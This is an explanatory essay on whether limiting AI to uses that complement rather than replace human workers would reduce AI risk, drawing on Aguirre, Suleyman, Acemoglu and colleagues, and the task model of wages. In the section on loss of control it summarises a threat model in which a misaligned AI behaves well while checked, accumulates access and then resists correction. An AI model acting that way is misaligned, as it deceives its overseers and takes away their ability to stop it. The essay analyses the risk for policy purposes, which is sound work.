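# Whether restricting AI to work that does not compete with humans is a coherent safety strategy

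## What is being proposed, and the ideas needed to follow it

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. A biologist who might once have spent months in the laboratory on a single shape can look at a prediction instead, but still has to decide which protein to study, what experiment to run and whether to trust the result. Suppose that another company sells a drug maker an AI system that does the biologist's whole job, from reading the literature and picking the protein to planning the experiments, ordering the materials, interpreting the results and choosing the next project. AlphaFold gives the drug maker a reason to hire biologists, while the second system gives it a reason to let them go and moves the choice of what to study from people to software.

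The strategy behind this contrast is to build AI that people use in their own work, and not to build AI that can take over both the work and the decisions in it. Some supporters hope this will do more than protect jobs. They reason that if AI systems never run laboratories, companies or governments on their own, people will keep the practical ability to correct or stop those systems.

The strategy has three main forms. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments block AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and that developers instead build "tool AI" that stays under human control. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that nuclear physics can advance without an AI nuclear physicist,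 because there are already human nuclear physicists who would welcome better tools.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, writing as head of Microsoft AI, proposes limiting AI systems by field of knowledge. The systems would be extremely capable in one field, such as medicine, and have limited autonomy, so that they "support and grow human roles".

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) want public policy to steer AI toward pro-worker technology, which they define as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They are concerned about pay, inequality and opportunity, so anyone who borrows their proposal as a safety measure has to explain how it would make AI safer.

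All three oppose the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Some four years before the 2026 proposal, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, had already objected to making competition with humans the measure of success. They argued that a field that judges itself by how well machines do without people will invest heavily in the machines and leave the decisions to a small group of engineers. They cited personal computers and search engines as products of another tradition, which aimed to extend what people could do.

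### Tasks, jobs, complements and substitutes

Economists treat a task as the basic unit of work, and a job as a bundle of tasks. A nurse takes blood, records doses, calms relatives and notices when something seems wrong with a patient. A machine can take over one of these tasks without eliminating the nurse's job, and can even make the nurse better at the other tasks.

Complementary use of AI raises the value of human work and the demand for it. A stethoscope, for example, is a complement to a doctor, because the doctor diagnoses better with it and it is of little use to anyone else. Substitutive use does a task in place of a person and lowers the demand for that person's work. A robot that installs electrical cable is a substitute for an electrician.

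Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the difference with aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of them in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They first imagine a headset with cameras, microphones and heat sensors that guides an untrained person through a repair step by step. An airline with this headset no longer needs to pay for a certified mechanic's knowledge, so pay falls even if the airline hires more people. They then imagine an assistant that takes in a mechanic's photographs, notes and diagnostic data, recommends tests, and fills in the paperwork. A trained mechanic with this assistant can repair rare faults that were previously too difficult. Both products help repair planes, and "helping technicians" could describe either one.

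The difference in pay comes from scarcity. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both work to prevent collisions, but in the economists' figures the guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's work in one to three days, while the controller's takes years to learn. So a product complements a worker only if it leaves the scarce part of the job with the worker. The mechanic's assistant takes over the paperwork, and that substitution is welcome because mechanics weren't being paid for their skill with forms.

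### Narrow or general, tool or agent

A narrow AI system can perform one task or a small family of tasks, and its makers have to retrain it for anything else. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, learns from a very broad range of text and images, and people can use it for many tasks without retraining it. Narrow systems can still be powerful. Chess programs beat every human player, and Aguirre thinks developers could probably train a narrow system to outdo people at nearly any well-defined task.

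A narrow AI system has a predictable scope. A chess program may play a move that no grandmaster foresaw, but it will only play chess. General-purpose models lack that guarantee because of how they learn. Text records the results of thousands of human activities, from accounting to flirting, so a model that gets good at predicting text has to pick up some ability at the activities themselves. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gained abilities this way that its trainers had neither intended nor predicted.

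The proposals conflict somewhat. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI can be a good collaborator because it learns from examples, handles messy information and acquires capabilities that nobody engineered into it. Aguirre considers those unplanned capabilities a main source of danger. An adviser that can help electricians or teachers with whatever problems come up at work probably needs some of the breadth that a safety-minded designer would like to remove.

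Tool AI informs people or carries out bounded requests, while people choose the goals and make the important decisions. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world without approval of each step. For example, a website that lists the trains to Lisbon is a tool. A system whose owner tells it "get me to Lisbon by Friday", and which then buys the tickets, books a hotel and moves three meetings, is an agent. The range between the two is continuous, and a tool can gradually become an agent as conveniences are added.

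Narrow systems are not always tools, and tools do not always complement human workers. The cable-installing robot is about as narrow as a machine can be, yet it replaces electricians in that work. A general-purpose model that helps a small-town lawyer check a contract, on the other hand, may raise the value of the lawyer's judgment. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre concedes that even if governments kept AGI off the market, huge displacement of workers would still be probable over a period of years, and some form of universal basic income or assets would likely be necessary. A restriction that keeps AI controllable may therefore leave many people's jobs exposed, and protecting jobs may do little to keep AI controllable. Much of the dispute is over whether one policy can do both.

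### Training a model and using it

Developers make a model by training a neural network, a mathematical structure that contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called "weights". In image recognition, for example, the network takes a picture as input and assigns a probability to each possible label. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct label gets a higher probability next time, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training a large general-purpose model of early 2025 took roughly 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Aguirre estimates that if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, without rest, they would need around a billion years to do that many.

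After a model is trained, a user gives it a goal by typing a request, and the model produces an answer. Developers can also add software that lets the model search the web, run programs, or feed its own output back in and continue. This software can turn a model that answers questions into an agent, sometimes without any further training.

A restriction can therefore apply in training or in use. Limits in training are much stronger because they remove an ability or never create it. AlphaFold, for example, cannot draft a lawsuit, so no rule against it is needed. A general-purpose model whose licence rules out legal work still has the ability, and only the licence, the software around the model and the customer's conscience prevent its use.

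### Two older arguments

The hope that computers would work with people instead of replacing them is about as old as the field. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) is its classic statement. J. C. R. Licklider, later a central figure in the funding of American computing, had tracked his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating, and plotting graphs. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, no two of which used the same measure. Making the numbers comparable took him hours, after which he saw the answer in seconds.

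Licklider proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while machines do the routine work in between. He also described an arrangement he did not want, in which people remain mainly to help the machine, doing whatever the engineers had found infeasible to automate. The technician in the talking headset is a fair example of this.

Acemoglu and colleagues quote Licklider's hope for this partnership, but Licklider did not expect it to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would outdo the human brain at most of what people then considered their own work, and he conceded them "dominance in the distant future". An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or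 500", he added. He also said only that people would set the goals in the early years at least. His argument is a weak case for restricting AI, by design, because it supports partnership only while people and machines are each better at something.

In the 1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) recounts that he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with it, a shock that partly led to his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage reproduced in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but "they ought not be given such tasks". He thought they might even reach the correct decision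 in some cases, but on grounds that no human being should accept.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book, which he took to deny that computers could reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, replied that he saw no way to bound the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. His claim was about what people should hand over to computers. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured patients. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that treatment by a machine would teach patients to regard themselves as objects. A few years earlier, in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he had complained that technologists ask how to make a system safe when an ordinary person would first ask, "Do we need these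 things?"

Unlike Licklider's argument, Weizenbaum's still applies as machines improve, since a better machine is still a machine. But part of it rests on the observation that nobody then knew how to make computers wise, so someone who claims to have found a way could dispute that part. The argument also applies far better to judges and therapists than to cable installers, and it binds only those who share Weizenbaum's moral view, which McCarthy did not and a hospital short of therapists may not.

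### From choosing a course to reversing one

When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, AI systems were still weaker at long-range planning and independent action than at other tasks, and large companies were spending heavily to close the gap. They have largely closed it. As of December 2026, general-purpose models work as agents across many professions, alone or in large teams, and often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Licklider and Weizenbaum asked which machines to build. Anyone who adopts the strategy now also has to decide what to do about the machines already in use. Companies would have to withdraw or limit products that sell well, and their customers would have to undo the arrangements they have made around those products. Models that anyone can download would be even harder to deal with, because nobody can recall the copies.

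For the strategy to make people safer under these conditions, several things have to be true together:

1. The restriction blocks a real path to harm. If the danger comes mainly from systems that would stay legal, keeping AI out of people's jobs does little about it.
2. Someone can draw the line between complementary and substitutive use clearly enough for an engineer or a regulator to apply it. The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, doubts this, and came away from the 2026 proposal unsure that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is.
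3. The line lasts, which means that people remain useful partners as AI improves, beyond the interim that Licklider allowed them.
4. Abilities come apart by domain, so that developers can make a system excellent at medicine and leave it poor at, for instance, breaking into computers.
5. Tools stay tools, although their users often gain by letting them act alone.
6. Companies can earn enough from complements to stop building replacements.
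7. Laws, contracts or technical limits hold against those who would still profit from crossing the line, in other countries as well as at home.

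## Which dangers the restriction would reduce

Keeping AI from competing with people makes people safer only if some harm depends on that competition. Four harms dominate the debate over advanced AI. AI systems might become impossible to correct or stop. People might slowly lose their influence as machines take over their work. A small group might use AI to rule everyone else, and an individual might use it to make a weapon or break into a power station. These harms have different causes, and the loss of people's work contributes to only some of the harms.

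### Loss of control

In the usual account of losing control of AI, a developer trains a system that is highly capable, can deal with almost any subject and works for long stretches without approval, but is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. It behaves well while anyone is checking, so its owners give it access to more computers, money and machinery. Eventually it resists correction and they can't stop it. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), most discussion of AI risk concerns either an abrupt takeover of this kind, possibly after a period of deception, or deliberate misuse.

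A company that wants to replace an employee needs a system that can understand vague instructions, handle unexpected problems and work for a week unsupervised. Developers who sell such replacements are therefore paid to build nearly the same combination of autonomy, generality and ability that Aguirre wants governments to block. A rule against selling replacements would remove much of the reason to build it.

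The restriction would also help prevent a loss of power to AI from becoming permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), depending on AI or handing it control for a while does not permanently disempower people unless they also have no realistic way of regaining power. A hospital whose doctors still diagnose patients can switch off a faulty AI system and see patients the next day, while a hospital that let its diagnosticians go ten years earlier has to keep the system running.

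A new system can be dangerous before anyone sells it, because its developer can use it for in-house research without ever offering it to an employer. Software that adjusts a national power grid thousands of times a second can also be dangerous, even though it competes with nobody because no person ever held that job. General-purpose models that people use as assistants can become agents with little extra work. In a footnote to Keep The Future Human, Aguirre admits that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

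Firms that use AI only to help their staff still come to depend on its supplier. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites 2025 figures in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through direct software connections. A failure at one supplier could affect many firms at once. Firms that had bought AI to assist staff would suffer the same failure as firms that had bought it to replace them, but they would still have staff to fall back on.

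### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to explain why the economy serves people. In a rich country, anyone with a few dollars can buy a cup, although the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it mostly don't know who will drink it. Most coffee drinkers have money because they can do useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and the share that pays for labour has stayed around 60 percent for over a century. Because the economy consists largely of people making things for other people, it mostly makes things that people want.

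Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people influence large institutions. People do so deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also do so without trying, because institutions can't run without human labour and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep workers alive, reasonably educated and willing to turn up. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this second kind of influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

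The mechanism is clearest in states. A government that depends on taxes gains when its citizens become more productive, and one that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools. It also needs police and soldiers, who come from the same families as the crowds they might be ordered to fire on, and who can refuse. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its secret police. If AI produced most of what the state taxes, watched the population and operated the weapons, the government could neglect or mistreat its citizens with little consequence for itself. Elections might continue for years, with politicians relying on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

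Culture works in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful a lasting ideology can be. That limit weakens if AI systems can write and spread ideas without help from human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would see all this coming and stop it, because the pressures push the same way in every institution. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to faster rivals. Workers stop learning skills that they expect machines to have soon, which speeds up their replacement. If the government responded by taxing AI and paying everyone an income, people who used to fund the government would depend on its payments just as it was losing its other reasons to look after them. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. In the milder version,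 people live comfortably but have little say over major decisions. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and food until they can no longer afford them.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those in power. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason and weakens the second. Drago and Laine argue that no one would then have an incentive to fund schools, even though parents would still want human teachers. This is their reply to the common objection that some jobs will survive because customers prefer a human.

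Their model for this future is the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or minerals and has little need to tax its people. They suggest watching where governments get their money. The curse has taken hold if AI companies come to supply anything like the share of revenue that oil supplies in Saudi Arabia. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich democracy in 2022, while oil supplied about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

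Keeping AI complementary breaks this chain at the step where institutions stop needing people. That gives the economists' pro-worker proposal the safety argument it lacked. Employers need workers whose skills command good pay, and a government that gets its revenue from millions of such workers has a reason to listen to them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which lays out AI risks as sequences of events, also puts the displacement of human labour at the point where gradual loss of control begins. Drago and Laine recommend AI that augments people, at least in the short term, and argue from history that the choice of technology can change whom rulers need. Bronze was scarce, so a small chariot-riding elite dominated the battlefield until iron, which could arm a whole infantry, spread power more widely.

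### How well the disempowerment argument holds up

The comparison with oil states is weaker than its frequent use suggests. *Debunking the 'curse of oil'* (2008) reports work by the economists Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad, who found that resource wealth neither improves nor worsens a country's institutions. Daw (2025), in *Natural resources and development*, still finds no consensus in the statistical literature on resources and economic performance. Norway earns part of its income from oil and is among the best-governed countries in the world, though it was a stable democracy before it found oil.

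Two autocracies that Drago and Laine discuss fit their argument less well. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. According to the research they draw on, the difference arose because rulers build welfare states only when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine answer that AI surveillance and cheap drones would remove that threat. They may be right, but then Omanis got their clinics because they could rebel, not because they were valuable as workers. If so, a population needs its police and soldiers to be human at least as much as it needs jobs.

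Surveillance may not make rulers very secure. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that advanced AI will make authoritarian states less stable in the long run, because they will have both large numbers of redundant, disaffected citizens and AI agents that feel no loyalty and can break the law.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disputes the economic step. He argues that if human labour loses its value, income flows to the owners of capital, who are human. They can have AI systems invest for them, and governments can tax what AI earns. Davidson therefore expects extreme concentration of power among people, and finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies could lose power unless their AI is misaligned. He guesses that a scenario in which alignment is solved but every human is still disempowered is about ten times less likely than either extreme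 concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose out, but it is much less reassuring for most people, since Davidson himself says that only a small fraction of people would own the capital. Someone with no shares and no wage is in much the same position whether AI systems or their owners no longer depend on them, and in either case they are there because AI replaced workers. Davidson's point about how long a restriction should last is stronger. He thinks that once there is good evidence that AI systems are deeply aligned, keeping them out of human roles would very likely do harm, because they would govern and make decisions better than people do. His claim that a slow danger leaves time to respond is less convincing, since the people with the most reason to respond would be losing influence.

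*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, by a self-described newcomer to the field, questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that institutions serve people fairly well at present. It cites a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that the majority generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Americans worked, paid taxes and voted throughout those years, so useful labour can't be enough to secure political influence. A policy that protects that labour would at best preserve the modest influence people already have.

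The prediction that societies would drift into disempowerment also leaves out people's capacity to resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, with no meaningful opposition as society slides toward catastrophe. Past technologies met organised resistance, and fear of AI could set off upheaval well before AI does. A movement to keep AI complementary to humans would be this kind of resistance, so the objection makes the danger look less certain and the strategy more feasible.

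Yet Kulveit and colleagues expect little from the restriction. They list limits on AI's autonomy among the possible responses but predict that such limits "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps". The more profit a rule makes companies give up, the harder they will work to get around it. If only some countries adopt the rule, the strongest economies may end up in the places where people have least power. *Position* (2026) accepts their argument but would intervene at a different point. It proposes taxing AI by the tokens it processes (the small chunks of text that language models read and write) before governments lose their reason to care about people. Such a tax is easier to define than AI use that complements human work, but it leaves people just as replaceable and makes them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

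### Concentration of power

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that an autocrat depends on a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that AI loyal to the autocrat could end this dependence. Automated armies would also make coups more likely, and a group outside government might even build such an army from scratch. *Extreme power concentration* points out that even AI that reliably does what its operators want gives them immense power by progressively removing their need for other people.

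The risk of a coup also depends mainly on AI replacing people, but only in a few jobs. Soldiers, police and judges can refuse an unlawful order, and a country that automated all its translators and truck drivers would still have them. Protecting every translator's job would not stop a general with ten thousand obedient drones from seizing power. A restriction designed to prevent coups would therefore start with the jobs in which people could block one by refusing orders, and would give little weight to protecting wages.

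AI tools that replace no workers can also concentrate power. Software that reads every citizen's messages would make a police analyst far more effective without taking anyone's job, because no state could ever have hired enough people to read them all. AI companies pose a similar problem. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies may build internal systems that match the intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons of states, without democratic checks. Such a company need not sell a product that replaces workers, so a rule about products would not cover it.

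Enforcing the restriction could worsen the danger of concentrated power. Drago and Laine regard locking down the laboratories and centralising the technology as the most likely way to bring on the intelligence curse, since whoever controls AI that can do all the work controls the economy. Aguirre's plan needs governments strong enough to stop companies from training the largest systems. In Keep The Future Human, he replies that superhuman AI would itself concentrate power in whoever held it, or in the AI, and he proposes publicly owned AI and personal assistants with a legal duty of loyalty to their users. The danger depends largely on whether the ban also binds the government that enforces it, because a government that kept such systems for itself would gain much more from the ban than one that gave them up.

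### Misuse by people

Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon today needs money and a team of chemists. Keep The Future Human observes that it is hard to find such a team and persuade them to do something plainly illegal, unethical and dangerous. AI could provide the same combination of skill and loyalty to almost anyone. In a sense this is substitution, because the machine does work that human experts would have refused to do. But the weapon-maker would never have offered these jobs openly, so no chemist loses a job and a rule about jobs would not apply.

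A rule that favours AI that complements workers may even make misuse easier. The AI assistant that helps an aircraft mechanic with unfamiliar faults extends what a trained person can do, and a similar assistant for chemists would do the same for a trained poisoner. Many lesser kinds of misuse don't require replacing workers either. Fraudsters can use AI to impersonate people, and companies can use it to generate material that a particular person will find hard to stop watching. Aguirre expects both problems to remain in a world where the only AI systems are tools.

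The measures that would stop someone from making a weapon are separate from this restriction. Aguirre wants strong limits on which powerful models companies may release to the public, since users can usually remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Drago and Laine want sellers of dangerous biological materials to check who their customers are, and firms that make DNA to order to screen each order, with AI estimating whether an unfamiliar sequence could cause a pandemic. They also want laboratories to monitor sewage for any germ that is multiplying. These measures would be equally effective whether AI helped biologists or replaced them.

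### Competing with people and endangering them

"Does not compete with humans" and "is not dangerous" are different properties, and six kinds of system show how far apart they can be.

| System | Does it compete with people? | Could it cause or enable large-scale harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Protein design | Little. It gives biologists more to test. | Yes, through misuse to design toxins or improve pathogens. |
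| Vulnerability finding | Partly. It does some security testing and helps engineers repair more. | Yes. Attackers can use the same list of flaws. |
| Automated AI research | Yes, but with a small profession. | Yes. It could speed up the arrival of systems that nobody can control, and give its owner a large lead. |
| Translation | Yes, directly. | Very little on its own. |
| Driving | Yes, with a very large workforce. | Crashes, and sabotage of whole fleets, but no takeover. |
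| Medical diagnosis | It depends on whether a doctor or a clinic without doctors uses it. | Wrong diagnoses, possibly many at once, but no takeover. |

The restriction would clearly allow protein design. A design program is given a task for a protein, such as sticking to a virus, and proposes a sequence of amino acids to do it. Biologists then have to make and test the protein, so better designs mean more work for them. The same program could propose a protein that blocks something the human body needs. Drago and Laine judged in 2025 that the need for physical materials and laboratory skills would still hold back anyone trying to engineer a pandemic with AI's help, but that protection does not depend on whether the program competes with biologists.

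The effect of using AI to find software vulnerabilities depends on who gets the results first. A software company can repair a flaw in its own product if it finds the flaw before a criminal uses it to break in. Drago and Laine worry most about old code that runs physical infrastructure at organisations without deep technical skill. Such an organisation may have nobody looking for flaws, which adds to the danger and also means that AI doing this work would not compete with anyone there.

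Automated AI research appears to fit the restriction, since it both competes with humans and endangers them. But a regulator who ranked systems by the number of jobs at stake would put it near the bottom of the list and driving near the top. The same ranking would overstate the danger from translation and driving systems. They threaten livelihoods, and a society may have good reasons to slow them down, but preventing an AI takeover is not one of them. Aguirre notes, however, that driving looks like a narrow task but requires extensive knowledge of the world to be done reliably enough for the road, so carmakers who start with a narrow system may end up broadening it.

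The same medical diagnosis software can fall in different places in the table depending on how it is used. A hospital can give it to its doctors or install it in a clinic that has none, and patients may face the same errors either way. Aguirre compares tools in general to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, but a chainsaw can seriously injure someone even though it has no plans of its own.

The table covers each system separately, so it misses their combined effect. A translation, driving or diagnosis program doesn't threaten anyone's freedom on its own, but if programs like these take over most work, people lose the usefulness that Kulveit and colleagues think protects them. Gradual disempowerment is the one danger that individually harmless systems can produce together, so it is the one danger for which it is reasonable to regulate competition itself.

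### The restriction as one layer among several

Supporters can accept these mismatches and reply that no single measure has to address every danger. Drago and Laine endorse the "Swiss cheese" approach to risk, in which every layer of defence has holes and a disaster happens only when the holes line up. They pair AI that augments people with technical defences against catastrophe and stronger democratic institutions. Aguirre also combines tool AI with liability, limits on release and new ways to share AI's profits.

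If three layers of defence each stop nine threats in ten and fail independently, one threat in a thousand gets through. If whatever defeats one layer also defeats the others, one in ten gets through. Against misuse, screening DNA orders and monitoring sewage can fail for quite different reasons, but keeping AI complementary to human work adds almost nothing to them because it stops hardly any of these threats. Against disempowerment, the restriction is a substantial layer, but it can fail for the same reasons as other layers. A company that profits from replacing workers can lobby against the restriction, fund the politicians who oversee labour laws, and pay for advertising that makes both the restriction and those laws look outdated.

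Layers can also weaken each other. Giving many people capable assistants keeps them useful and spreads power, but it also gives criminals the same assistants. For this reason, Drago and Laine want defences against catastrophe alongside wide access. Aguirre's limits on what companies may release reduce misuse, but they also make power somewhat less widely spread. The layered approach therefore works best against loss of control. A rule against AI that replaces people removes commercial demand for autonomous systems, while shut-down mechanisms and testing deal with the systems that companies build anyway.

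### What each form of the strategy protects against

Aguirre's proposal directly targets loss of control and the concentration of power that superhuman AI would bring. It offers much less protection against disempowerment. Without AGI, AI agents would replace far fewer people outright, but Aguirre's concession about large job losses still applies. He adds in Keep The Future Human that skilled work such as writing, interpreting law and giving medical advice may be at least as exposed as less skilled work.

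Aguirre's case for stopping short of AGI rests on modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators, in which wages rise while machines take over parts of jobs and then crash once they take over too much. But in the simplified version that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages collapse before automation is complete, so a ban on the last step could come too late. Drago and Laine describe a variant in which machines quickly take over many tasks and then stop, leaving the rest to people. Wages fall sharply and later recover. A restriction that held would have roughly this effect, with a painful period of unknown length before the recovery. Aguirre also wants a basic income, and more respect and reward for work that is hard to automate. The income would keep people fed but make them dependent on the state, a danger Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

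Suleyman's systems, confined to one field and limited in autonomy, would also mainly reduce the risk of losing control. Their effect on misuse depends on the field. A system limited to contract law would be little help to someone planning a poisoning, but one that covers all of medicine would include a good deal of information about disease that could be misused. Confining systems to one field does little to protect jobs, since a system that excels at medicine is well suited to replacing doctors, whatever role Suleyman intends doctors to have.

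Pro-worker policy, as the economists propose it, is the form of the restriction that addresses gradual disempowerment, because it is meant to keep human skill scarce and valuable. It makes loss of control somewhat less likely by shrinking the market for autonomous systems that replace workers, but it does not change the risk of misuse. A policy built around jobs and wages also gives nobody an obvious reason to stop a government from automating its own army, since the government would not be selling a product or laying off private workers.

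## Where helping ends and competing begins

Pro-worker policy can protect people's influence only if someone can tell which AI products raise the value of human work. Economists often approach that problem with the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have been developing since 2018. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) is the newest full statement of the model.

### What a machine does to a job

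The model divides the work of making and selling a product into tasks. For a smartphone, these include design, chip manufacture, assembly, stock control and advertising. Each task goes to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply.

Suppose robots take over part of the assembly. The assemblers now have fewer tasks to share among themselves, which pushes their pay down. Economists call this the displacement effect. Phones also become cheaper to make, so the economy produces more and needs more of every remaining task, which pushes everyone's pay up, including the assemblers'. This is the productivity effect. In the simplest version of the model, where workers can't move into each other's tasks, the two combine as follows, with every change in percent:

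change in a group's wage = (growth in output − share of the group's tasks lost) ÷ λ

λ (lambda) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. *Tasks at work* treats values below 1 as the realistic case, since a second screen doesn't make up for a missing battery. If λ is 0.5, and the robots take 10 percent of the assemblers' tasks and raise output by 2 percent, the assemblers' pay falls by 16 percent and everyone else's rises by 4 percent.

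Average pay rises in this model whenever a machine is cheaper than the workers it replaces, but it may hardly rise. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for machines that are only just good enough to replace workers. Assemblers lose as much work to a mediocre robot as to an excellent one, but the mediocre robot produces less growth to offset that loss. Labour's share of national income falls in both cases.

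New tasks do the opposite. Radiography produced images that somebody had to interpret, and radiology became a major occupation. Workers gain tasks as well as a share of the growth. Both raise their pay, and labour's share of income goes up. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialities that did not exist in 1940, according to a count cited in the pro-worker proposal by Acemoglu and colleagues.

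### Five kinds of technology

The pro-worker proposal extends this model into five categories of technology, most of which it illustrates with an electrician's work.

| Category | Example | Value of the worker's expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool. | Up or down | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper replaces the first one. | Up or down | Little change |
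| Automating | A robot installs the cable. | Down | Down |
| Expertise-leveling | A pulse oximeter, a device that reads blood oxygen, lets a medical technician do a test that used to need specialists. | Up for newcomers, possibly down for the specialists | Up or down |
| New task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics, and lighting that responds to who is in the room | Up | Up |

Even a cable stripper can lower electricians' earnings. An electrician who has one works faster and still needs all of their training. But every other electrician can buy one too, and then the price of installing cable falls. If the price falls faster than output rises, electricians earn less. Upgrading the stripper can have the same effect.

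*Tasks at work* derives this result formally, using the example of a sturdier, lighter hammer. If λ is 0.5, a hammer that makes carpenters 10 percent more productive lowers their pay by about 10 percent relative to everyone else's, and most of the benefit goes to people who buy carpentry. The chapter therefore warns against using "augmenting technology" as a catchphrase for everything that works alongside people. Drago and Laine advise building AI that augments people, but a tool can augment workers and still leave them with less bargaining power.

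Automation harms workers more when it takes over a task that took them years to learn. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors because they saved typing, but went on strike in 2023 partly because AI threatened the storytelling that studios pay them for.

Technology that creates new tasks avoids these problems because nobody was doing the work before. Networks and sensors made the cabling in modern buildings much more complicated, and electricians had to learn to plan, install and maintain it. The third product that Acemoglu and colleagues imagine for aircraft mechanics is a simulator that retrains them to service spacecraft. The retrained mechanics would compete with almost no one, since hardly any spacecraft mechanics exist yet. But a new task raises pay only if it requires a scarce skill. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and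 delivery, and they paid little because almost anyone could learn the work.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, attacks the framework for approving of only one of its five categories. Its *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) points out that a tractor would count as labour-augmenting and so fail the test, although living standards have risen largely because people found ways to do old tasks with less labour. Acemoglu and colleagues can answer that they never called the other four categories undesirable and only want more of the fifth. Someone who wants to restrict AI to the fifth category can't give that answer, because the restriction would rule out the tractor. A workable restriction would also have to allow ordinary tools if they raise demand for the people who use them.

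### One tool in three markets

Suppose a new tool cuts the time an electrician needs to wire an office from 10 hours to 5, and the price also halves. The effect on total hours depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. Customers will have 2<sup>*e*</sup> times as many offices wired, so for every 10 hours electricians used to work, they now work 5 × 2<sup>*e*</sup>.

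| Elasticity of demand | Offices wired, for each one before | Hours of work, compared with 10 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 7.1 (down 29 percent) |
| 1 | 2 | 10 (no change) |
| 2 | 4 | 20 (doubled) |

The same tool, with the same instructions, is a substitute for electricians in the first row and a complement to them in the last. An engineer inspecting the tool could not tell which row applied.

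The example also favours the tool by assuming that the price halves. If labour is only half the cost of wiring an office and materials are the rest, halving the hours cuts the price by a quarter. Even with an elasticity of 2, hours then fall from 10 to about 8.9, and demand would need an elasticity of about 2.4 to keep hours at 10. If the contractor employing the electrician faces no competition and keeps the whole saving, the price stays the same and hours halve. So a regulator would have to know about the contractor's costs and competitors as well as its customers.

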